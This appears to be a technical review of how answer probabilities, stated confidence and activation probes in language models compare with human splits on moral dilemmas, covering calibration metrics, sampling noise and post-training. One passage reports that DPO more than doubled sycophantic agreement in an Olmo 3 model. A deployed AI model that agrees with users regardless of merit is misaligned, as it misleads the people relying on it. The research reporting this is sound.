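# How well probe scores, answer probabilities and stated confidence track human disagreement on moral dilemmas

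## Three ways to read a model's confidence in a moral judgment

When a large language model gives a single verdict on a moral question that divides people, its answer doesn't show the disagreement, but its confidence may still reflect some of it. Researchers can measure that confidence in three ways. They can read the probability the model assigns to its answer, ask the model to state its confidence, or fit a small classifier, called a probe, to the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the question. The results can differ widely, and which measure best tracks the division in human opinion is an open question.

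In an invented case, Ana's dying father wants to know whether her brother, who broke with him years ago, has been asking about him. The brother has not, but Ana says he has. A researcher asks 100 people whether the lie was acceptable, and 60 say yes and 40 say no. This is a contested case, a moral question on which a sizeable share of respondents gives each answer. The human split is the share of respondents giving each answer, here 60/40.

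### From text to an answer probability

Suppose the researcher gives a model Ana's story, two options labelled A (acceptable) and B (unacceptable), and the word "Answer:" at the end. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Every layer adjusts each vector using the ones before it. By the upper layers, the last token's vector contains information about Ana, her father and the lie. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations.

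To predict the next token, the model takes the final vector at that position and compares it with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up), and the result is the token's logit, a score with no upper or lower limit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(l(i)) / Σ exp(l(j))

Here l(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes all the values positive, and the division makes them sum to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

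If the model puts 0.83 on "A", 0.11 on "B" and the remaining 0.06 on everything else, such as "It" at the start of a longer reply, the researcher drops the 0.06 and divides the other two by 0.94. The results, 0.88 and 0.12, are the answer probabilities. A softmax over the two permitted logits alone gives the same result. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Dropouts in Confidence* to measure 32 open models on dilemmas about self-driving cars. They began the model's reply with the word "Case" and read the logits of "1" and "2". Those two tokens held 0.984 of the probability on average before rescaling, so rescaling discarded very little. When the permitted tokens hold only a small share, the rescaled number describes a choice the model would rarely have made.

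Using letters or digits as answers avoids two problems with using words. A word like "unacceptable" may take several tokens, and it competes for probability with "wrong", "not acceptable" and other paraphrases. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) argued in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a model has to see the options before it chooses, because otherwise its probability is spread over paraphrases. Labels also avoid the problem of multi-token answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that all of its main tokenizers encode each letter from A to J as exactly one token.

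The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five open models and four sets of factual questions, the average token score for free-text answers rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. With lettered options, the context had much less effect on the comparison with stated confidence in four of the five models. This may make the problem smaller for moral dilemmas, where researchers usually offer two choices. If a model reasons at length before answering, the probability of its first token may also differ from the probability of its eventual verdict.

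In Ana's case, the model's probability of 0.88 is well above the respondents' 0.60. The gap between its two logits is ln(0.83/0.11), about 2.0, and a 60/40 split would need a gap of about 0.4. Dividing all logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax shrinks the gap, and a T of about 5 would bring this model to 60/40. Fitting such a correction is called recalibration. If the model also gives 0.88 to a case on which people split 95/5, any T will give both cases the same probability, so a single temperature cannot match both splits.

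### Confidence in the model's own words

Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model gives for how sure it is of its answer. Kim and Kang used a prompt from earlier work that tells the model to give its best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) up to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

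Asked about Ana, a model might write "85%". It generates those characters through the same softmax as any other text, and nothing in the architecture ties them to the 0.88 it placed on "A" a moment earlier. If the two figures agree, training made them agree. A practical advantage of stated confidence is that anyone who can send a prompt can collect it. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) compared stated confidence with probes in open models, but had only stated confidence for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

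The researcher could also ask the model how many people out of 100 would call Ana's lie acceptable. The answer is a stated split, an estimate of how people would divide. It is easy to confuse with stated confidence because both are percentages that the model writes about the same case. But "85% sure that the lie was acceptable" and "about 60 in 100 would agree" are compatible, since many people hold firm views on questions they know are controversial.

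*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected both a model's stated confidence and its estimates of human disagreement on 144 moral scenarios. In one prompt, the model rated a scenario from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), estimated how much human participants would vary and the standard deviation of their ratings, and then gave its confidence in its own rating on a scale from 1 to 7. In another prompt, the model had to estimate the share of participants choosing each of the nine ratings. The confidence question was "How confident are you in your answer to Q1?", so its meaning depends on Q1. In a second part of the study, on family values in 32 countries, Q1 was the model's estimate of the average human response, so the same question measured confidence in a prediction about people rather than in the model's own moral judgment.

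Confidence is similarly ambiguous in human psychology. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) separates a person's private confidence, the confidence that the person expresses, the uncertainty of a computational model and the apparent certainty of a group. It also points out that philosophical work on moral uncertainty concerns one agent weighing rival views, and does not directly cover how to respond to other people's confidence. Someone who is unsure about Ana's lie may doubt a fact (will the father find out?) or a principle (does kindness excuse deceit?), and neither doubt is a measure of how many people disagree. A model's confidence might still track human disagreement, since cases that divide a population may also be hard for any single judge, but that is an empirical question.

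### A probe on the activations

The third signal skips the model's output. A researcher runs the model on many moral cases, saves the activation vector h at one layer and one position for each, and gives every case a label, for instance whether most respondents found the act acceptable. An ordinary fitting procedure then finds a list of weights w, as long as h, and a constant b, so that the score

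s = w·h + b

comes out positive for cases with one label and negative for cases with the other. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), converts the score into a number between 0 and 1.

With three dimensions instead of several thousand, Ana's case might give h = (1.2, −0.5, 0.8), and the fitted probe might have w = (1.0, 0.4, 0.5) and b = −0.4. The dot product is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.4, the score s is 1.0, and the sigmoid gives 0.73. The score before the sigmoid is the probe margin. Its sign shows which side of the decision boundary the case falls on, and its absolute value divided by the length of w is the distance from that boundary. Whether a small margin means that people disagree about a case depends heavily on the labels used to train the probe, because a majority label is the same for a 60/40 case and a 95/5 case.

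A probe's training labels therefore determine what it measures. Kale's probes use the formula above, but estimate whether the model's answer to a trivia, logic or mathematics question is correct. The probes in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) detect motives from activations at the position where the model is about to produce a rating. That study first standardises each dimension of h by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

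Fitting a probe leaves the language model unchanged and takes little compute. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) needed only one 20-gigabyte graphics card to extract the activations and train the probes. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to a model to predict whether it could answer a question, but they retrained the whole model along with it, so the resulting scores are weaker evidence of what the original activations contained. Researchers prefer linear probes for a similar reason. A more flexible classifier may work out the answer from other information in the activations, whereas a linear one, according to *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), tests for information that is already explicit in them.

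The answer probability, like a probe score, is based on a linear reading of the model's activations. With two permitted answers, the softmax reduces to σ(l(A) − l(B)), where l(A) and l(B) are the answers' logits. Each logit is a dot product with the final vector, so their difference is also a dot product, with weights equal to the stored vector for "A" minus the stored vector for "B". (Most models normalise the final vector first, which does not affect the point.) The answer probability always uses the last layer and weights learned by training the model to produce text, whereas a researcher picks the layer for a probe and fits its weights to a chosen target. A model's middle layers could therefore contain good information about human disagreement that its answer probabilities reflect poorly.

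### From base model to assistant

Further training can change what reaches the output. Developers start with a base model, which is trained only to predict text. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. On average, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. If 60% of the verdicts written about cases like Ana's were favourable, an ideal base model would give a favourable verdict a probability of 0.6. This is reason for some optimism about base models, although the people who write about moral cases online are not a random sample of respondents. Base models are also hard to question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows one completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention Jeb Bush,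 John McCain and an international convention on plant varieties.

Post-training turns such a model into an assistant, usually in several stages.

**Supervised instruction tuning** continues the training on prompts paired with good responses. Lambert says it teaches format and the basics of following instructions. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a much narrower set of texts.

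In **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, a language model generates several responses, people choose between them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the choices. The developer then adjusts the language model to earn a high predicted reward, usually with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pairwise comparisons may hide how strong a preference was.

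**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses the same kind of data without a reward model. It fits the language model directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using a loss like that of logistic regression (*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, 2026). Like RLHF, DPO is a form of preference tuning.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** gives the model a reward when a program confirms its answer, such as the result of a calculation or code that passes its tests. No program can check a verdict on Ana's lie, so this stage can change moral answers only as a side effect.

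Preference tuning can push a model's answer probabilities further toward one verdict on a contested case, even with no error in the data or the reward model. Suppose that annotators compare the two bare verdicts on Ana and 60 in 100 prefer "acceptable". Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in reward, so a perfectly fitted reward model scores "acceptable" higher by ln(60/40), about 0.41. The best trade-off between reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model then multiplies the starting odds by exp(0.41/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. A model that starts at 60% ends at 69% if β is 1, and at 99% if β is 0.1. DPO has the same optimum. This calculation doesn't show how often such sharpening happens, because real preference data consist mostly of longer responses on other subjects and real training runs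 stop short of the optimum.

The order of the stages varies. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, whose developers publish their methods, go through supervised tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with whatever the user says) more than doubled after the DPO stage. Tracing a change to one stage requires a saved copy of the model after each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses several series of saved copies, including one from Apertus 1.5, in which reinforcement learning comes before DPO, and one from a version of Olmo 3 with reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model.

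### Two questions

The first question is which signal best follows the human split. Such a signal would score near 0.6 in Ana's case, and over many cases it would rise and fall with the share of people who give each answer. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) observes that research on model confidence has mainly judged uncertainty by whether the answers are correct, a standard that fits poorly where people reasonably differ.

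The second question is which signals preference tuning damages. Tuning acts directly on output probabilities, so it seems most likely to damage answer probabilities and stated confidence. Probe scores might be unaffected if tuning mostly changes how the model turns its activations into outputs and leaves the information in them intact. But tuning also changes the weights that produce those activations, so it might equally damage probe scores. No known study measures all three signals on the same contested moral cases, before or after tuning, and much of the relevant evidence comes from trivia and mathematics, where questions have right answers.

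## What calibration means when people disagree

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Ana's lie has no such outcome to check. If a model assigns 0.60 to "acceptable", researchers could compare that number with at least three things, and the right value differs for each.

A model's probability for "acceptable" could refer to the majority verdict, the share of people who accept the lie, or the model's own uncertainty about whether the lie was right. Of the 100 respondents, 60 accepted the lie. If they are a random sample, the chance that most people in the wider population would accept it is about 0.98, while the best estimate of the share who would is 0.60. The model's own uncertainty could differ from both. A model that gave great weight to honesty might put 0.10 on "acceptable", and no survey could prove that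 wrong.

These targets are easy to confuse. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that a common explanation of calibration, that an event with a 70% probability should occur 70% of the time, fits the first two targets. The "event" may be that the model's answer is correct, or that a person picks that answer. So a model may spread its probability evenly because people's answers differ or because it can't answer the question. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about models that produce many different answers. Baan and colleagues suggest using a model's probabilities only for human variation and adding a separate component to predict the model's errors.

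Correctness calibration means that confidence matches how often answers are right, while split calibration means that the score for an answer matches the share of people who give it.

### Ten cases scored two ways

The usual measure of correctness calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps:

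ECE = Σ (n(m)/N) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here n(m) is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. Calculating accuracy requires a correct answer for every case, and when people disagree, researchers commonly use the majority's answer.

Suppose people split 60/40 on each of ten cases. One signal gives the majority answer a score of 0.60 every time, and another gives it 0.95.

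| Measure (lower is better) | Signal at 0.60 | Signal at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE against majority labels | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Error against the shares | 0 | 0.35 |
| Expected Brier score against a randomly drawn respondent | 0.24 | 0.3625 |

Both signals pick the majority answer in all ten cases, so their accuracy against majority labels is 1. The 0.60 signal matches the share of respondents exactly, yet its calibration error is 0.40, eight times the 0.05 error of the 0.95 signal. Scoring against the respondents' shares reverses the ranking, with errors of 0 for the 0.60 signal and 0.35 for the 0.95 signal.

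The Brier score is the squared difference between a score and an outcome coded 1 or 0. If the outcome is the answer of one respondent drawn at random, the first signal's expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and the second's is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625. For a share p and a signal q, the general formula is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the disagreement among respondents, and no signal can remove it. The second is the signal's error. The total is lowest when q equals p, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. But a proper scoring rule doesn't correct for a poor choice of labels. Against majority labels, the scores would be 0.16 and 0.0025, and the signal at 0.95 would again score better.

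In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in real data. They used ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human judgments per item, from *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020). In most items, a person reads a sentence and decides whether a second one is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Measured against majority labels, an "oracle" that outputs the observed share of people choosing each answer had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an older language model fine-tuned for the task, scored better, at 0.14. Baan and colleagues argue that a classifier that reproduces the human distribution should count as perfectly calibrated, so calibration should not be measured against majority labels.

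The reversal also occurs between trained models. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained one model on ChaosNLI's majority labels and another on the share of annotators who chose each label. The majority-trained model had the lower ECE against majority labels (0.036 versus 0.098) but did worse on all four comparisons with the annotator shares.

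One way to answer Baan and colleagues is to keep ECE and change the labels. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) draw a random annotator's answer for each item, compute the ECE, and average it over 100 draws. With many cases like the ten above, this gives errors close to 0 and 0.35. It is a reasonable repair, but it still averages over bins and can hide errors on individual cases.

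### The human split as a standard

The human split has practical advantages as a standard. Researchers can observe it, and it keeps a record of the 40 people who objected to Ana's lie, whom a majority label leaves out. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls the corresponding aim distributional pluralism: a model should give each answer as often as a chosen population does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* writes this as

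P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where P_M and P_H are the model's and the humans' probabilities of answer y to question x, and g specifies the group.

Some papers question whether opinion should be the standard for moral judgments at all. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) describes a contest in which people guessed an ox's weight and their average guess came very close. That worked because the ox had a weight that someone could check. The paper argues that moral questions have no answer of this kind, and that the average judgment often reflects the status quo. Its example is discrimination against Roma people, which the majority supports in some parts of Europe. *What should AI see?* (2022) similarly warns that deriving what ought to be done from the majority's intuitions may lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities.

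*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that Baan and colleagues' 2022 proposal conflates the share of annotators who choose an answer with the probability that the answer is correct. A population may be misinformed, in which case a model should not copy its answers.

This is a good objection to treating a split in opinion as the probability of being right. An abolitionist in 1750 could have been almost certain that slavery was wrong while knowing that most of her neighbours accepted it. Scoring her certainty against their opinions would count it as a large error. But the objection is much weaker if the aim is only to describe opinion. A score of 0.60 for Ana's lie can accurately estimate what people think without implying anything about whether she did wrong. Likewise, a signal that differs from the split is a poor guide to disagreement, but the model's moral view may still be sound.

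A split depends on who answers, even when it is used only as a description. If half of Ana's respondents came from a group that split 90/10 and half from one that split 30/70, the total would be 60/40, which describes neither group. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* lists the need to choose a population in advance as a limitation. Baan and colleagues (2022) concede that assuming a single human distribution is a simplification.

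### Distances and correlations

ECE compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a bin. Measures that compare the model with people case by case avoid this. The simplest is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions p and q:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

With two answers, the distance between a signal and the human split is the difference in either answer's share, so a signal at 95/5 is 0.35 from a 60/40 split. Baan and colleagues used this measure in their 2022 study.

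The Jensen–Shannon distance first averages the two distributions to get m, then measures how far each is from m:

JS(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p(i) log₂(p(i)/m(i))

The Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 to 1. For 60/40 and 95/5, the average distribution m is 77.5/22.5 and the distance is about 0.37. Some papers leave out the square root and report the divergence, which is 0.14 here, so readers have to check which one a table contains.

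In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to write down a probability for each category of a news sentence (factual, opinion or mixed), then compared the results with the votes of five people. The average divergence from the votes was 0.13 to 0.16 for the full probabilities, and 0.26 to 0.30 when the researchers kept only each model's top category. The full probabilities therefore held information about human votes that the top category alone lacked. This was not a moral task, and five votes give only a rough picture of opinion.

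Cross-entropy, −Σ p(i) log q(i), is another common choice, but it makes cases hard to compare. Lower scores are better, yet a perfect match to a 60/40 split scores 0.67 (using natural logarithms), while a signal that misses by 5 points, giving 0.90 on a 95/5 case, scores 0.22. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a competition on learning from disagreement, cites such counterintuitive properties as the reason for dropping cross-entropy. The competition now uses the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation, and the Wasserstein distance for ordered scales. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability has to move, so on a moral scale from −4 to 4, predicting 3 when people answer 4 is penalized far less than predicting −4.

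A correlation measures whether a signal's uncertainty rises with human disagreement. Researchers often measure that disagreement by the entropy of the answers, −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), which is 0.97 bits for a 60/40 split and 0.29 for 95/5. For ratings, they can use the standard deviation. Neither measure depends on which side has the majority. A model that gives "unacceptable" a probability of 0.60 has the same entropy as respondents who split 60/40 in favor of "acceptable", so a model can have a high correlation and still get every majority wrong. In the ten-case example, a correlation can't be computed because all the cases have the same split.

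### Recalibration changes the scale but not the order

Suppose the share of people who give the majority answer is 0.60 in one case, 0.75 in a second and 0.90 in a third. Signal A gives 0.69, 0.90 and 0.988 for these cases, and Signal B gives 0.75 for all three.

Before any rescaling, signal B has the lower error. Its average score equals the average share, so its ECE against the shares is 0, and its mean total variation distance is 0.10, compared with 0.11 for A. But B gives every case the same score, so it contains no information about which case is the most divisive, and no rescaling can make it match the shares. Dividing A's log-odds by a temperature of 2 turns its scores into 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, which match the shares exactly.

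A temperature is an example of an increasing function. Such functions can stretch or squeeze the scale but keep the cases in the same order, so any measure that uses only the order, such as a rank correlation, stays the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, depends only on ranking and does not measure whether the numbers are meaningful. Tracking disagreement and being calibrated are therefore separate properties, and a signal that tracks disagreement can be calibrated with a modest number of labelled cases.

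If the function also shifts the scale, for example to correct a model that leans toward "unacceptable", the order of the cases by their probability of "acceptable" stays the same, but their order by closeness to 50/50 may change. With three or more answers, even scaling by a temperature alone can slightly change the order of the cases by entropy.

In Kohli's experiments, fitting a temperature to the majority-trained model raised the correlation between its entropy and human entropy only from 0.487 to 0.491. Label smoothing brought the model's distributions closer to the human ones on average, but the correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at every strength. Smoothing adds the same amount of uniform doubt to every training label, so it can't teach a model which cases are doubtful. Training on the actual shares of human answers raised the correlation to 0.64.

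The result of recalibration also depends on the labels used to fit it. Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the labels split 70/30 in one cluster of points and are clear in the others. Fitting a temperature to majority labels cut the ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against randomly chosen annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%. The majority label is the same throughout the ambiguous cluster, so the fit improves as the model's confidence there approaches 1. On ChaosNLI, where RoBERTa was extremely overconfident at first, fitting to majority labels did help, lowering the ECE against randomly chosen annotators from 27.8% to 10.6%. Fitting to the share of annotators who chose each label lowered it to 3.2%, and fitting to one randomly chosen annotation per item did about as well, at 2.8%. Researchers may thus need only one respondent per case to recalibrate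 a signal on moral cases, if they have many cases, but they need far more respondents to evaluate it.

### How many respondents a comparison needs

A measured split is an estimate. If n people answer independently, the standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true share of 60%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 respondents and about 5 with 100. With 20 respondents, there is a 13% chance that the minority answer gets more votes and a 12% chance of a tie. For two of their sets, Nie and colleagues selected items on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed. After 100 people had answered, the majority label changed for 25% of the items in one set and 32% in the other.

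This noise limits how well any signal can score. With 20 respondents, a signal that always gave the true share of 0.60 would still miss the observed share by about 9 percentage points on average. For correlations, the limit is often called the noise ceiling and equals the square root of the reliability. Reliability is the fraction of the variance in observed shares that comes from real differences between cases.

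Suppose the true shares have a standard deviation of 15 points, or a variance of 225, and sampling 20 respondents per case adds a variance of about 120. The reliability is then 225/345, or 0.65, and the ceiling on the correlation is 0.81. If a researcher keeps only the contested cases, the standard deviation might fall to 5 points. The reliability would then drop to 25/145 and the ceiling to about 0.42, so a correlation of 0.4 could come from a nearly perfect signal. With 100 respondents per case the ceiling would rise to 0.71, which is why studies that concentrate on contested cases need the most respondents.

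Ceilings in other fields vary widely. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates a ceiling for ratings of how safe streets look in images of 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The semantic ratings in *SCRIBE* (2026) would need about 14 raters per item to reach a reliability of 0.90 out of context, and 25 to 29 in context. These figures depend on how much the items differ and how consistent the raters are, so they don't apply to moral dilemmas.

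Entropy estimates from small samples also make people look more united than they are. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, gives the approximate bias as −(K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits for K answers and n annotators. With two answers and three annotators, this is an underestimate of about a quarter of a bit. If a case splits people 60/40, three annotators will all agree 28% of the time, making the case appear undisputed. Corrections exist, but they can give different results. On a dataset of emotional texts with about 3.4 annotators per text, the choice of estimator changed Inoshita's figure for the lowest achievable error rate from 26% to 39%.

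Kohli measured how many annotators different goals require. Ten per item gave 91% of the available improvement in matching the human distribution, but only 74% of the improvement in the entropy correlation, which levelled off between 20 and 50 annotators. Item entropy computed from three annotators correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy from all 100. A dataset may therefore have enough annotators per item to estimate how far a signal is from the human shares, but too few to show whether the signal identifies the divisive cases.

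### Disagreement, hesitation and confusion

You can't tell from one round of votes what caused a 60/40 split. Perhaps 60 people firmly accept Ana's lie and 40 firmly reject it. Perhaps all 100 are torn, and each would accept it six times out of ten. Or they may agree about the lie but read the question differently, with some taking "acceptable" to mean "understandable" and others "right".

Asking the same people again would separate firm disagreement from hesitation. Firm respondents would repeat their answers, while those torn 60–40 would do so only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Researchers can also let people say they are undecided, for example about which patient should receive a kidney, or ask how confusing they found a scenario.

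ChaosNLI shows how a survey can merge these causes. It told annotators who felt uncertain to choose the best category anyway, so their uncertainty was recorded as ordinary votes. Nie and colleagues screened out careless workers by testing them on items with near-unanimous answers, but the remaining workers could still face ambiguous items. One item pairs a description of an elderly woman who "crafts a design on a loom" with the statement that she is sewing. Of 100 people, 35 called the statement definitely correct, 34 definitely incorrect and 31 neither. Many of them probably disagreed about what "sewing" means, not about what the woman was doing.

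*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* measured how divided people were over moral dilemmas separately from how certain they were. The researchers took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and commenters judge whether the poster was at fault. Each dilemma had at least 50 verdicts, and there were 54,827 in total. The researchers deliberately chose mostly divisive dilemmas, and in 105 of them the minority made up 30% to 50% of the verdicts. A language model then classified each comment as certain or not, which gave the share of certain comments on each side.

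When the minority was smaller than about 30%, the majority was usually more certain. Near an even split, either side could be more certain.

The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 2,159 participants recruited online. Each person judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence on a four-point scale, then answered again. Between answers, participants saw some information about the Reddit verdicts, except for a control group, who labelled the topic of each dilemma instead. A judgment counted as weakened if the person switched sides or became less confident, and as strengthened if they kept their verdict and became more confident.

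| Information shown | Weakened | Strengthened (of those not already at maximum confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty of each side | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Split in verdicts | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Participants who saw only the split weakened their positions 27.3% of the time when they learned they were in the minority, compared with 7.9% of the time when they were in the majority. When participants saw both kinds of information, certainty on their own side was still associated with less weakening, but certainty on the other side had no clear association with it. Because participants were randomly assigned, the rates in the table are good evidence of an immediate effect. The evidence about each side's certainty is weaker because it comes from regressions whose final form differed from the preregistered one.

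What people know about the split therefore affects their confidence in a moral verdict, and sometimes the verdict itself. This matters when forum data is used as the human standard, because commenters on Reddit can usually read earlier comments before they post. Their verdicts may not be independent, and the standard errors above would then understate the uncertainty. The same people could also split differently on the same dilemma in a private survey than on a forum.

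## Answer probabilities compared with human moral judgments

Researchers have often measured how sure language models are of their moral answers, but they have seldom compared the results with how people split on the same cases. Some studies read the probability of an answer token, while others ask a model the same question repeatedly and count its answers. Some compare models with people on each case. Others compare only averages over thousands of cases, which can match exactly even when models and people differ on every case.

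### Reading tokens and counting answers

Counting sampled answers is the only option when a company withholds token probabilities, and it also works for free text. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) defines the "action likelihood" of an action as the total probability of all replies that choose it. "A" and "I would tell the lie" would count toward the same option. Because there are too many possible replies to add up, the researchers sampled replies at a temperature of 1 and used a fixed procedure to assign each one to an action.

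For one-token answers sampled at temperature 1, the share of samples that give an answer roughly estimates its token probability. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.90, there is a 12% chance that all 20 of 20 samples will match it, so 20 identical answers can't reliably distinguish 0.90 from 0.999. Sampling at a lower temperature also makes a model look more confident than it is. With two possible answers, one with a probability of 0.75 comes up about 86% of the time at temperature 0.6.

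Scherrer and colleagues built a survey called MoralChoice and gave it to 28 models. It has 687 scenarios with one clearly better action, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, so answer probabilities carried some information about which questions were hard. But the researchers designed the ambiguous scenarios to be hard and did not poll people on them. The result is also only a difference between two large groups of scenarios, which a model could produce without distinguishing a scenario that splits people 60/40 from one that splits them 80/20.

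Newer models' answers are less evenly split on the same scenarios. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) collected 60 answers per scenario from 22 models on 302 of the ambiguous scenarios. For 19 models, the median probability of choosing the action that breaks a moral rule was below 0.5. For most developers, newer releases favored keeping the rule more strongly, often with a probability below 0.25 of breaking it, while the 2023 models tended to be near 0.5.

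Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 dilemmas with a seven-point scale, from strongly preferring one option to strongly preferring the other, and recorded the probability each model gave to its own most likely answer. The average was 0.69 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1.00 for Qwen-3.7-Max. The Claude figure comes from 20 samples per dilemma and the others from first-token probabilities. The 0.69 may understate how certain DeepSeek-V3.2 was about which option it preferred, since a model can divide its probability between 6 and 7 and still be certain which side it favors.

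A probability that is always close to 1 can vary little with human disagreement. Differences as small as that between 0.999 and 0.99999 might still carry some information, which token probabilities could reveal but a few dozen samples could not. Wang and Koch had the data to check this, because 56 of their dilemmas came from a dataset with an average of about 309 written human responses per dilemma. But they were studying how models react to social pressure and did not compare the models' distributions with the human ones.

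### Confidence in the Moral Machine dilemmas

Kwon and colleagues used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the platform gathered human decisions from 230 countries. The dilemmas vary along nine dimensions:

- more people or fewer
- young or old
- fit or unfit
- male or female
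- high or low social status
- humans or pets
- pedestrians or passengers
- people obeying or breaking the law
- swerving or staying on course

The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios for each dimension and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" from 32 open models.

Confidence was defined as (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of the preferred answer. It is 0 for an even split, 0.04 for 60/40 and 0.81 for 95/5. Confidence varied more between models than between dimensions. Most Gemma models were confident on every dimension and the Llama models were relatively unsure throughout, though a few models, such as Qwen3-0.6B, varied a lot between dimensions. People strongly prefer saving more lives but are much less decided about whether the car should swerve or stay on course, while most of the models were about equally confident on both. This is some evidence that answer probabilities do not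 track human disagreement, although the comparison is between whole dimensions rather than individual cases.

The study also divides uncertainty into parts, where H(p) is the binary entropy, the entropy of a choice between two answers:

total entropy = H(average p)
conditional entropy = average of H(p)
mutual information = total entropy − conditional entropy

The total entropy of a model's answers is the sum of conditional entropy, which reflects doubt about individual scenarios, and mutual information, which measures how much the answer depends on the scenario. Suppose one model gives the answer "1" a probability of 0.5 in each of two scenarios, and another gives it 0.95 in the first and 0.05 in the second. Both average 0.5 across the scenarios, so both have a total entropy of 1 bit. For the first model, all of it is conditional entropy. For the second, only 0.29 bits are conditional entropy,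 and the other 0.71 are mutual information.

Kwon and colleagues then added noise to the models with dropout, which developers normally use only during training. In a model's attention layers, a set of weights determines how much each token's vector draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. The researchers used dropout to set a random 5% or 10% of those weights to zero. Total entropy rose, mainly because mutual information rose. Conditional entropy hardly changed, so dropout did not make the models more hesitant about the typical case.

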